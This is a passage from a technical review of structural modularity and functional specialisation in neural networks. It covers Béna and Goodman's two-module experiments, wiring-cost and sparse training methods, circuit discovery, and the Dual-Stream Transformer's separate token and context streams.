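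Each module also has its own readout, and the module with the largest output value supplies the network's answer. During training, the error signal goes to the winning module and reaches the other only through the connections between them. Béna and Goodman chose this arrangement to minimise interactions between the modules other than through those connections.

### What a Q score of 0.4 allows

The score $Q$ is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share expected if the same connections were rewired at random. Two modules of $n$ neurons have $2n^2$ internal connections and $2pn^2$ connections between them. The internal share is therefore $1/(1+p)$. Random rewiring would put half of the connections inside modules, so

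$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

$Q$ is 0 when $p = 1$ and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as $p$ approaches 0. Researchers would usually call a network with $Q$ above 0.4 very modular. Setting $Q = 0.4$ gives $1 - p = 0.8(1 + p)$, so $p = 1/9$, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction.

With 69 connections, nine-tenths of the network's wiring is within modules, yet each neuron receives an average of nearly three connections from the other module. The task needs far fewer connections, because four that each carried a yes or a no would have $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns, enough to identify any of the ten digits.

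| Connections each way | $p$ | Share of wiring inside modules | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 99.8% | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 98.4% | 0.484 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 90.1% | 0.401 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 86.2% | 0.362 |
| 625 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

Going from one connection to ten multiplies the capacity for communication by ten but changes $Q$ by only 0.014. $Q$ also does not account for module size. With 100 neurons per module, the same score of 0.4 would allow about 1,111 connections each way. This version of $Q$ does not reflect connection strength either, so a very strong link counts the same as a very weak one.

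Indirect routes make the boundary more porous still. Because each module has dense internal wiring, a single connection lets any neuron in one module influence any neuron in the other within three steps: one step to reach the sending neuron, one to cross and one to spread out. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, studied such routes in recurrent networks with 16 inputs in four groups. One of their tasks was to average each group over five time steps, which a network does best by keeping the groups apart. They summed the influence of routes of every usable length,

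$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1} (\alpha W^*)^k,$$

where $W^*$ is a rescaled table of all the connection weights, $L$ is the number of time steps and $\alpha$, set to 0.8, discounts longer routes. The power $k$ picks out routes made of $k$ connections.

The part of $R$ that runs from inputs to outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal solution, while the direct weights among the hidden neurons had a correlation of only 0.24. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because hidden neurons have no natural order, and a perfectly modular arrangement listed in the wrong order would also correlate poorly. Still, it shows that longer routes can keep information separate even when the wiring has no obvious boundary. Sharma and colleagues suggest that results like Béna and Goodman's have the reverse explanation, with longer routes mixing information even though the wiring is modular. On this view, structural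 modularity leads to functional modularity only if the longer routes also keep the modules' information separate. They propose testing this by computing $R$ for networks with different levels of structural modularity.

### Three measures of specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured the link between each module and each digit in three ways. Each measure gives a score $M$, which they convert to a common scale using the value $b$ that would mean no link at all:

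$$\bar{M} = \frac{M - b}{1 - b}.$$

A module's specialisation $F^m$ is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The specialisation of the whole network is

$$F = \frac{|F^1 - F^2|}{2}.$$

Suppose a classifier can identify the first digit from module 1 with 91% accuracy and the second with 28% (invented figures). Chance is 10%, so the converted scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and $F^1 = 0.7$. If module 2 shows the opposite pattern, $F^2 = -0.7$ and the network scores 0.7. If both modules favour the same digit by the same amount, the network scores 0, because they have not specialised in different digits.

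For the probing measure, Béna and Goodman freeze the trained network and train a new classifier to identify one digit from one module's output. A module counts as specialised if the classifier does well on one digit and badly on the other.

For the ablation measure, they again freeze the network, but train a single classifier on the combined states of both modules. They then mask the whole state of one module and record how much worse the classifier does on each digit. Unlike most of the ablations described so far, this one measures the accuracy of a newly trained classifier rather than the network's own answer to the odd-or-even task. It shows where information about a digit is available, but a module could hold that information without using it.

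For the correlation measure, which needs no new classifier, Béna and Goodman take pairs of examples that share one digit and calculate how similar a module's internal states are for the two examples. They compare this with the average similarity across all pairs. If a module's states are much more alike when the first digit is the same, but not when the second is, the module responds mainly to the first digit.

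All three measures showed the same general pattern, with specialisation weak even at $Q$ above 0.4 and rising sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. The rise is sharp partly because of the scale, since networks with anywhere from 69 connections down to one all fall within 0.1 of the maximum $Q$. Béna and Goodman found the relationship clearer when they plotted specialisation against $p$ on a logarithmic axis, which spreads out the sparse end. In practice, the number of connections relative to what the task needs is a better guide to likely specialisation than $Q$ is.

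The agreement between the measures is reassuring, since they could have disagreed. If a module received the other digit's full identity but used only whether it was odd or even, a probe would detect the unused information and give a low specialisation score. After this first experiment, however, Béna and Goodman present their results mainly with the probing measure, so their findings about pathways, module size and timing are mostly about what a classifier can read from each module, and only indirectly about what an ablation would do.

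The most specialised networks were also poor at the task. Béna and Goodman report accuracy of about 60% at the sparsest wiring, which they describe as slightly above chance. A network whose modules never communicated could do equally well by always giving the second digit, which is right for the half of all pairs in which one digit is odd and the other even, and for the tenth in which the digits are identical. High specialisation at this extreme may therefore mean that the modules work largely independently. Networks that specialise and still combine their results are more interesting to an analyst, but accuracy rose as specialisation fell.

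### Separate, fused and shared pathways

In the main experiment, each module has its own input and its own readout, a design Béna and Goodman call separate pathways. In their fused design, each module has its own input, but both feed a common readout. In the shared design, both modules receive both images.

The modules specialised much more when each received a separate image than when both received both images. With separate images, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules. With shared images, it depended most on module size, and the modules specialised once each was too small to recognise both digits alone. Larger modules can both learn to recognise both digits, which is the duplication that the theory predicts when channels have the same information and spare capacity.

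Separating the outputs had the opposite effect. Networks with fused output pathways were more specialised than those with fully separate ones, and did not need such extreme limits on size or wiring to specialise. Competition between the readouts probably explains this. With separate readouts, one module often produced most of the answers, and Béna and Goodman found this more often in densely interconnected networks. A module that always produces the answer must be able to output either digit, so it scores as unspecialised.

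Béna and Goodman point out that such a network does have a division of labour, with one module answering and the other providing context. Their measures don't detect it because they test whether each module specialises in one digit. An experimenter who ablated the answering module could likewise see worse performance on both digits and wrongly conclude that the modules had no distinct roles. The main result, which comes from the separate design, therefore depends partly on how that design picks an answer, and a near-maximal $Q$ is not a general requirement for specialisation.

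Specialisation increased when Béna and Goodman used a narrow output layer, with five neurons between the modules and the readout. They suggest that this left the output layer less able to do the recognition itself. If so, the modules had to do more of it, which gave them more opportunity to differ.

Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits were the same, and found that a strong correlation prevented specialisation even where the wiring favoured it. If the digits usually match, each module's own image is good evidence of the other module's digit. Modules specialised more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet instead of digits. Learning to recognise one module's inputs is then less useful for recognising the other's.

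Correlation may not be the whole explanation. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives exact conditions under which neurons represent different variables separately in a simple linear network that saves energy and has no negative activity. These conditions depend on which combinations of values occur, so correlated variables can still get separate neurons if their combinations are sufficiently spread out. In Béna and Goodman's experiment, unequal digits become rarer as the correlation rises, but remain possible unless the digits always match. The theory therefore suggests that these rare combinations may matter as well as the overall correlation, but it does not establish what should happen in Béna and Goodman's networks, which are nonlinear and learn a classification task.

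Other work supports the view that a modular design needs some further pressure to produce specialised modules. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of learning in linear modules, starts from the observation that a modular architecture guarantees that parts can be combined but not that they specialise. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* used a penalty on shared information as the pressure, and the two groups in its networks took on different functions before they developed distinct wiring. Structure can therefore follow function during training, whereas designers of separated pathways usually expect structure to come first.

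### Specialisation during a single run

A recurrent network processes its input over several steps, and Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at each step in the fused design. They first kept the images constant and varied when the modules could communicate. With many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as communication began and then stayed level, because all the information was available from the start and a single exchange was enough.

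They then mixed each image with several others to add noise that changed at every step. Each step now provided new evidence about the digits, so continued communication was useful. In highly interconnected networks, specialisation kept falling throughout the run, especially when the noise was strong.

In a third version, each module's input was pure noise until its digit appeared at a random time, and the modules could communicate throughout. Neither module was specialised before the first digit appeared. The module that received this digit then began to specialise in it, and so did the other module while its own input was still noise, using information received through the connections. Once both digits were present, each module first specialised in its own, and the specialisation then faded. These changes were faster in networks with more connections.

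The same module can therefore appear to have different jobs at different moments. When only the first digit has appeared, module 2 carries information about that digit, so an experimenter who examines it then would see what looks like part of the system for recognising the first digit. A few steps later, when the second digit is present, the module looks like a specialist in the second digit. Both results are correct, but reporting only the average over the run would describe neither moment well.

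Timing should affect ablation in a similar way. Silencing module 1 before any communication removes the network's only processed information about the first digit. Silencing it after a large exchange may do less damage, because module 2 now holds some of that information. An ablation that lasts for the whole run removes both the module's own processing and everything it would have sent. Béna and Goodman did not run ablations limited to particular steps, so this is a prediction from their measurements.

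One way to separate these effects is to silence a module at different stages of a task and, in another test, cut only its outgoing connections. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes such an experiment on 20 recurrent networks fitted to recorded activity from the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. The researchers silenced the group of model neurons thought to process the stimulus or the group thought to hold it in memory, either during the stimulus or late in the delay that followed. They also set the connections between groups to zero at chosen times. In a two-module network, cutting the connections before and after the first exchange would show when the shared information crosses, and both modules could still process their own images.

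### How much the design can establish

Béna and Goodman trained networks across the whole range of connectivity between the two modules, so they can attribute differences in specialisation to the change in connections. Most studies of separation in language models cannot vary one feature so finely. The comparison is imperfect because networks with more connections also have more adjustable weights and perform the task better. A stricter test would compare networks with different wiring but equal accuracy, perhaps by adding neurons to the sparser ones, although module size also affects specialisation.

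Béna and Goodman also decided in advance which neurons belonged to which module, whereas the modules lesioned in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* formed during training under a penalty on wiring. A network with fixed modules could keep its two functions separate while spreading each across both modules, and none of the three measures would detect this. Béna and Goodman acknowledge this possibility.

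In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two of them, meaning that one ablation harms the first task and spares the second, while another ablation does the reverse. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons used the tanh function, a smooth curve that levels off at both ends, ablating the neurons most associated with each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Searching for a better way to divide the neurons raised the score only to 0.08.

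Saha and colleagues then ablated subspaces, which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They learned a transformation that re-expressed the network's activity as a new set of coordinates, set the coordinates for one task to zero at every time step, and converted the result back. The score rose to 0.37 when the transformation could only rotate the activity, and to 0.47 when it could also stretch and skew it. The two tasks had separate machinery that no division of the neurons had revealed. A low score from Béna and Goodman's measures therefore means that the two wired modules have not specialised, which is weaker than saying that the network's functions are mixed beyond separation. (Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computation in common, whereas recognising one digit is much like recognising another, so the same method might find less in Béna and Goodman's networks.)

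The small scale also limits what these experiments show about language models. They used two modules of a few dozen neurons, ten digits and a rule that needs one bit, whereas in a language model many functions share information and no one knows how much each needs from the others. Béna and Goodman note that if structural modularity fails to guarantee specialisation in a setting so favourable to it, one should not assume that it will in harder cases. But they also note that a setting this simple might lack whatever causes specialisation in larger networks. They used only supervised training, and did not compare $Q$ with other measures of structure.

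The main limitation is that the study measures specialisation, not whether an analyst can work out how the network solves the task. A score near 1 would show that each module carries mostly its own digit, but not how the modules recognise the digits, what crosses between them or how that signal changes the answer. The sparsest networks would be a good place to look, because they have one connection in each direction and so only two signals to examine. If the tidy solution is correct, each signal should depend on whether the sender's digit is odd or even, and hardly at all on which odd or even digit it is. Activation patching could test this. Replacing the signal sent for a 3 with the signal sent for a 7 should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing it with the signal sent for an 8 should make the receiving module behave as though the other digit were even. These networks get only about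 60% of answers right, so the test might also show that the signal carries little useful information. Networks with a few more connections would then be better candidates, though they would have more signals to decipher.

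## Networks trained to have modular or sparse wiring

Researchers can also train networks to develop separate pathways by penalising long connections, rewarding clusters or limiting the number of nonzero weights. Some of the resulting networks look modular in a diagram, some have smaller circuits for a given task, and in some, ablating one part does more selective damage. These properties need to be tested separately, although researchers often treat a modular diagram as a sign of the other two.

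### How training can separate a network

Early work measured how separate the parts of ordinary networks already were. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which the strength of each link is the absolute size of a weight. They used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 clusters $X_1, \ldots, X_{12}$ and scored the division with the normalised cut:

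$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the links that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ sums the weights of all links attached to each neuron in the cluster, so it counts internal links twice. Two clusters with an internal weight of 10 each and a weight of 2 between them would have volumes of 22 and an n-cut of $2/22 + 2/22$, or about 0.18. A low n-cut means that the network divides easily, which the paper calls clusterability. Twelve equal clusters in a network with uniform weights would have an n-cut of about 11.

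Filan and colleagues also tried to increase clusterability. In one method, they penalised certain eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the weights, because a graph divides more easily when these are small. In another, they changed only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron a random tag, then strengthened the links between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. Both methods made small networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

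Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and charges for the length of its connections. Training minimises

$$\ell = \ell^{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}| + \sum_{i,j} y_*\,|b_{ij}|\right), \qquad d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y_*.$$

The first term, $\ell^{\text{pred}}$, is the ordinary prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $w_{ijk}$ connects neuron $j$ in one layer to neuron $k$ in the next. Its length $d_{ijk}$ is the horizontal distance between the two neurons plus the gap between layers, $y_*$. The last sum penalises each neuron's bias $b_{ij}$, a constant added to the neuron's input, as though the bias were a connection of length $y_*$.

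The neurons in each layer are evenly spaced between 0 and $A$. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.5$, a weight of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if it connects two aligned neurons and 2.5 if it spans the full width. With $A = 0$, all connections have the same length, and the penalty reduces to L1 regularisation, a standard method that penalises the total size of the weights and so encourages only sparsity.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave an important neuron far from the neurons it works with. At intervals (every 200 steps in several of the experiments), the method therefore picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and swaps each with whichever neuron in the same layer reduces the penalty most. Each neuron keeps its connections, so a swap does not by itself change what the network computes or the result of an ablation. It only changes how heavily each connection is penalised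 during later training.

Later researchers varied this method. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) keeps each neuron at a fixed position and repeatedly deletes connections and grows new ones, favouring short ones. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, kept the swaps but made the penalty logarithmic. For connections of the same length, an L1 penalty is the same for two weights of size 1 as for one of size 2. A penalty of $\log(|w|+1)$ is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight, so it favours fewer connections.

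Networks can be trained to have modular or sparse wiring without assigning positions to neurons. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) added a loss that rewards clusters for having little interaction with each other. Their score for this separation reaches 1 when no connections cross between clusters. They also call the score clusterability, but unlike the n-cut, it rises as clusters separate. Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks without encouraging clusters. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training.

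### Diagrams that look modular

A network can become easier to divide without becoming organised, because a few large weights among many small ones leave weak connections where it can be split. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. Before pruning, L1 regularisation made their simplest image classifiers more clusterable in absolute terms but less clusterable relative to the shuffled copies. Dropout increased clusterability on both measures.

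*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that networks trained on random data they could not learn became more clusterable after pruning, but no more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Sparsification alone had produced the increase, so a network can score high for modular structure without any useful division of labour. Similarly, high $Q$ did not guarantee specialisation in Béna and Goodman's networks.

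The diagrams in *Seeing is Believing* are more convincing where the right division is known. In one task, a network had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which have no inputs in common. Modular training produced two parallel modules, each connected to the right pair of inputs, but raised the prediction error from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On two other formulas, the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very small values.

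A third task shows that ablation results can be confusing even when the wiring diagram is clear. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Its diagram had three separate branches, but removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to a majority vote, but each branch must supply only part of the evidence, because if each could compute the answer alone, the remaining two would still produce it. The ablations show that all three branches are needed for the task, but reveal little about what each contributes. The representations inside the branches were more informative, because two of the branches arranged the numbers in circles.

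Soligo and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agents moved around a small grid to reach a goal or the correct one of two keys. As the penalty increased, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement, with horizontal coordinates feeding the left and right actions and vertical coordinates feeding the up and down actions. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the modules eventually became fully independent, partly because the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on useful information about the obstacles. In the task with two keys, both modules kept the input that identified the correct key at every penalty strength, because both needed it.

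A sparse diagram can also help when a network does not split into separate modules. Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong, in which it moves along a single axis. Its network formed a single sparse module, and 37 parameters were enough for a perfect average score. The diagram showed strong connections from the opponent's position, revealing a flaw that other researchers had already found in Pong agents. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agent can rely on the opponent's position, but this would fail against a different opponent. When Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without that input, it performed only slightly worse.

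### Whether circuits become smaller

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether modular training helps software find circuits. He trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits: one with no penalty, one with an L1 penalty alone, one with L1 and the distance penalty, one with L1 and neuron swaps, and one with all three.

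The first task was to find a circuit that detects circles. Nainani paired images of an 8 with images of a 3, and images of a 6 with images of a 5. Nainani then patched the activity of one neuron at a time from the network's run on the 8 into its run on the 3, and measured how far the output remained from the normal output for the 8. The $k$ neurons in each layer that brought the output closest to that for the 8 formed the circuit. A second task was to find a circuit that detects straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

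Nainani measured faithfulness by the logit difference, the gap between the circuit's output and the original network's, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit. The table gives the results for circles first, then for lines. The share of connections is one minus the sparsity he reports.

| Training | Logit difference | Connections in the circuit | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 / 7.12 | 13.7% / 13.7% | 95.4 / 86.5 |
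| L1 alone | 2.34 / 1.38 | 4.5% / 4.4% | 94.3 / 86.1 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 / 1.69 | 3.7% / 4.2% | 94.8 / 86.9 |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 / 1.47 | 1.8% / 1.9% | 94.3 / 86.5 |
| Full method | 1.27 / 1.33 | 1.4% / 1.6% | 93.8 / 84.5 |

The full method did best on every measure, but L1 alone produced most of the gain in faithfulness, accounting for 86% of the total fall in logit difference on circles and 99% on lines. On lines, the full method's 95% confidence interval overlaps those of all three partial methods. The intervals come from repeatedly sampling images for one trained network of each kind, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if Nainani retrained the networks.

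Another problem with the comparison to the unpenalised network is that penalties on weights tend to shrink a network's outputs, which could reduce the logit difference even if the circuit were no more faithful. Accuracy avoids this problem. When Nainani used the circle circuits to tell 3s from 8s, the full method's circuit was 97.0% accurate and the L1 circuit was 96.1% accurate.

The size of the circuits depends partly on the procedure. If the experimenter fixes how many neurons to keep in each layer, a network with fewer connections automatically gives a circuit with fewer connections. That would explain why the unpenalised network's circuit was the same size on both tasks. Nainani observes that networks that are already sparse give sparser circuits.

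He had also expected modularity to narrow the search and make it faster. Compared with the unpenalised network, the full method cut search time by 1.7% on circles and 2.3% on lines. The reduction is understandably small, since the software still tests every neuron. Training the methods with swaps took almost 1.5 times as much memory and far more time. Running the finished network took 1.7% longer than with L1 alone.

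Neither task establishes what the circuits detect. An 8 differs from a 3 in more than its closed loops, so a circuit could tell them apart without detecting circles. Nainani also warns that extreme sparsity might leave neurons that each respond to a mixture of unrelated features. A small circuit of such neurons could be harder to understand than a larger one.

Golechha and colleagues found that their cluster loss reduced circuit size more modestly. They pruned an image classifier to find the circuit, or set of parameters, it needed for each of ten kinds of object. Without the cluster loss, the circuits had 61% more parameters on average (range 33% to 90%). For handwritten digits, the ten differences they report average about 38%. They also trained a small transformer on modular addition with the cluster loss. Its internal representations suggested the same algorithm that other researchers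 had found in ordinary transformers, so the loss can change a network's wiring without changing its algorithm.

Gao and colleagues controlled better for ability by comparing a sparse and a dense language model with matched loss on Python code. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations each, such as whether a variable's name should be followed by code for adding to a set or for extending a string. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is an average over these tasks, for circuits that reach the same loss.

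Part of that difference may come from how Gao and colleagues measured it. They counted connections but pruned nodes, so if ten nodes in a dense model each connect to ten others, the circuit has 100 connections, including any that hardly matter. Pruning connections directly, which they suggest as an improvement, might shrink the dense circuits considerably. Still, 100 connections are harder to trace than a handful, so the sparse circuits have a practical advantage.

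Gao and colleagues' sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, whereas making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. The team had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

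Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict a second failure besides the one on long lists. Because the circuit works by averaging, they expected an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment to cause an error. With such a bracket present, the model closed a simple list as though it were nested. They also found that dense models of similar ability failed on long lists, so understanding the sparse circuit revealed a weakness in ordinary models too.

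A small circuit is not necessarily isolated from the rest of the network. The four main components of the circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Explaining a weight's role does not show that removing the weight would affect only one ability.

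### Whether ablations become more selective

The 2025 study of wiring costs tested this with lesions. It trained recurrent networks of 131 units to recognise human activities, such as walking and falling, from sensor data. It placed the units at random points on a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible connections. After training, an algorithm divided each network into the groups that gave the highest $Q$. The study then removed one group at a time, without retraining, and measured accuracy on seven kinds of activity.

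In the paper's example, training with a wiring cost produced four distinct modules. Removing any one of three of them severely reduced accuracy on several activities, so none of the three served only a single activity. The paper gives contradictory accounts of how removing module 1 or 2 affected the recognition of falling. It reports that removing either module did no harm and could even improve recognition, but it also lists falling among the activities that suffered. If the improvement is real, the removed module may normally have provided evidence for a competing answer.

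To compare networks, the authors calculated how unevenly each lesion affected the activities. If $a(i,\beta)$ is the relative change in accuracy on activity $i$ after removing module $\beta$, the task variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{task}}(\beta) = \left\langle \left[a(i,\beta) - \langle a(i',\beta)\rangle_{i'}\right]^2 \right\rangle_i,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over activities. A second measure, module variance, compares the effects of different lesions on the same activity. Both were significantly higher with a wiring cost, for all three methods of rewiring that the authors tried.

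Task variance rises when a lesion does more damage overall, even if the lesion is no more selective. Suppose removing one module reduces accuracy on two tasks by 10 and 20 percentage points, and removing another reduces it by 40 and 80. Each lesion harms one task twice as much as the other, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and 20 for the second. With the same 131 units, the networks trained without a wiring cost formed more modules, so those modules must have been smaller on average, and removing a smaller module would usually do less damage. The higher variance in the networks trained with a wiring cost could therefore come partly from larger lesions.

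Soligo and colleagues found more clearly selective effects in their grid-world agents. The algorithm for finding modules tended to split modules that spanned several layers, so they adapted it to merge neighbouring groups when this made the groups more isolated and more similar to groups based on correlated activity. They then tried to disable each module by setting all its weights to −50.

In an agent that moved in three dimensions, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In an agent trained to reach a key, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a less strongly penalised version of that agent, the reductions were 91% for one module and 42% for the other. An agent that makes fewer moves in one direction must make more in others, so move counts alone cannot reveal off-target harm. But in the tasks with obstacles, the proportion of moves that ended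 in failure did not rise, which suggests that the remaining modules still selected suitable moves.

Soligo and colleagues also reversed the sign of every weight in a module, which sends the agent the wrong way. In the three-dimensional task, this reduced the agent's success by 73% on average, compared with 36% for disabling a module. Weights of −50 are far from anything the network learned, and they suggest that changing activity instead may work better in more complex networks. All three agents were trained with the penalty, so these tests do not measure how much more selective they are than standard agents. At the point where modules emerged, success had fallen by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

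Golechha and colleagues tested a language model with four clusters by switching off all but one at a time. For each example that the intact model got right, they counted how many of the four clusters failed when left on alone. All four failed on about 1% of examples in the clustered model, compared with about 30% in a model without the cluster loss. They interpret this to mean that the clustered model depends less on many modules at once.

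The same result could also mean that the clusters are redundant. If only one of the four clusters fails when used alone, each of the other three is enough to produce the right answer. Removing any single cluster might then do no harm, so the ablation would have no selective effect. If all four fail when used alone, the example may still not need all four, since some pair might be enough. To find specialised modules, an experimenter would need to show that different clusters are sufficient for different kinds of example.

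The sparse language models give good evidence that circuits are necessary for their tasks. When Gao and colleagues mean-ablated the few nodes in a circuit and left everything else intact, performance on its task collapsed, so the rest of the model could not fully compensate. Testing whether the effect was selective would also require measuring the damage to the other 19 tasks. Sparse training had not removed all redundancy. In the bracket circuit, a later attention layer largely repeated the depth signal from an earlier one. Zeroing the later contribution raised the model's general loss by 0.004 nats, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised it by only 0.0007.

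### Sparsity or grouping

Training for modules usually also removes connections, so it is hard to tell whether sparsity or grouping produced a result. If a layer has four equal clusters on each side and no connections between clusters, it keeps a quarter of its possible connections. A fair control for Golechha and colleagues' smaller circuits would therefore be a layer with the same number of connections arranged at random.

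Distance penalties have a similar problem. At a fixed $\lambda$, spreading the neurons out increases the penalty on almost every connection, so the penalty becomes stronger overall as well as more local. In Nainani's results, adding the distance penalty to L1 cut the circle circuit from 4.5% of connections to 1.8%. Some of that reduction could come from the stronger pressure towards sparsity. Adding swaps to L1 alone had a much smaller effect.

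Soligo and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of sparsity and grouping. They varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, with and without the distance penalty and the swaps, and compared agents that performed similarly well. Both additions made the modules more isolated, but less so as the sparsity penalty increased. They suggest this is probably because extreme sparsity separates pathways wherever the neurons are. The distance penalty also produced a closer match between groups of connected neurons and groups of neurons with correlated activity, and this benefit grew with the sparsity penalty. Swaps did not improve the match. Grouping may therefore help to align structure with function even where sparsity is enough to isolate the pathways, although correlated activity is weaker evidence of shared function than ablation.

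The evidence suggests that sparsity is the main cause of smaller circuits. L1 alone produced most of the reduction in Nainani's networks, and Gao and colleagues obtained much smaller circuits without rewarding groups or short connections. The 2025 study of wiring costs provides the best-controlled comparison for selective ablations, because its networks had the same number of connections with and without the cost. Its results suggest that grouping matters for selectivity, but this is uncertain because the modules differed in size. A stronger test would train both kinds of network to equal accuracy, divide each into the same number of equal-sized groups, and check whether removing each group has more selective effects than removing random units.

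## Language models with separate token and context streams

Kerce and Fox fixed the pathways in the Dual-Stream Transformer before training, with rules about which parts of the model can write to each stream, whereas wiring penalties let pathways form during training. Their small models have 23 to 29 million parameters and were trained on grade-school material in mathematics, science and reading. Ablations of these models and their successors show that both streams matter, and that changing the training signal makes some attention heads more influential. But none of these ablations compares two models that differ only in whether the streams are separate.

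### How the two streams work

At each token's position, the model's running total is the sum of two streams:

$$x = x_t + x_e.$$

The token stream, $x_t$, starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. The context stream, $x_e$, starts at zero. In layer $\ell$, the attention heads add to the token stream, and then the feed-forward block adds to the context stream:

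$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(x^{(\ell)},\, x_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}\big(x_t^{(\ell+1)} + x_e^{(\ell)}\big).$$

These equations omit normalisation. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together and converts the sum into a score for each possible next token.

The attention term has two inputs because heads use both streams to determine which tokens to attend to, but copy content only from the token stream. Suppose the input is "The Colosseum is in", and an early feed-forward block retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. In a standard transformer, a later head could copy "Rome" to the last word. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, the fact is in the context stream, which heads cannot copy. It can still cause a head to attend to "Colosseum", but the head copies only the token stream's content there, so a later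 feed-forward block has to retrieve "Rome" again.

Only this restriction on copying distinguishes the two streams from a single stream. If heads copied from the sum of the two streams, every block would read the sum, and the sum would change exactly as an ordinary residual stream does. The two streams would then only record which blocks had written what. Kerce and Fox use that version as their single-stream baseline.

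Most routes for self-repair therefore stay open, because every later block reads the token stream, either alone or as part of the sum.

A stricter version freezes the token stream at the original embeddings, so heads and feed-forward blocks both write to the context stream. Heads can then copy only the original embeddings, so removing one head cannot change the content available to later heads. It can still change which tokens they attend to and the output of later feed-forward blocks.

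### Mixing between heads

Kerce and Fox also vary how much the heads' channels mix when heads copy content, when they write it out, and inside the feed-forward blocks. With two heads and two numbers per head, the weights for independent and Kronecker mixing look like this:

$$W_{\text{ind}} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & 0 & 0\\ c & d & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & e & f\\ 0 & 0 & g & h\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{kron}} = \begin{pmatrix} p & 0 & q & 0\\ 0 & p & 0 & q\\ r & 0 & s & 0\\ 0 & r & 0 & s\end{pmatrix}.$$

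Kronecker mixing sends scaled copies between channels but, unlike independent mixing, cannot rearrange the numbers within a channel. Kerce and Fox describe a hierarchy in which Kronecker mixing can do whatever independent mixing can, but the matrices show that each can do things the other cannot. With 6 heads and 516 numbers per position, an independent step has $6 \times 86^2 = 44{,}376$ weights and a Kronecker step has 36. Kronecker mixing in the attention heads still gave a slightly lower loss, so limited communication between heads seems to help more than extensive mixing within each head.

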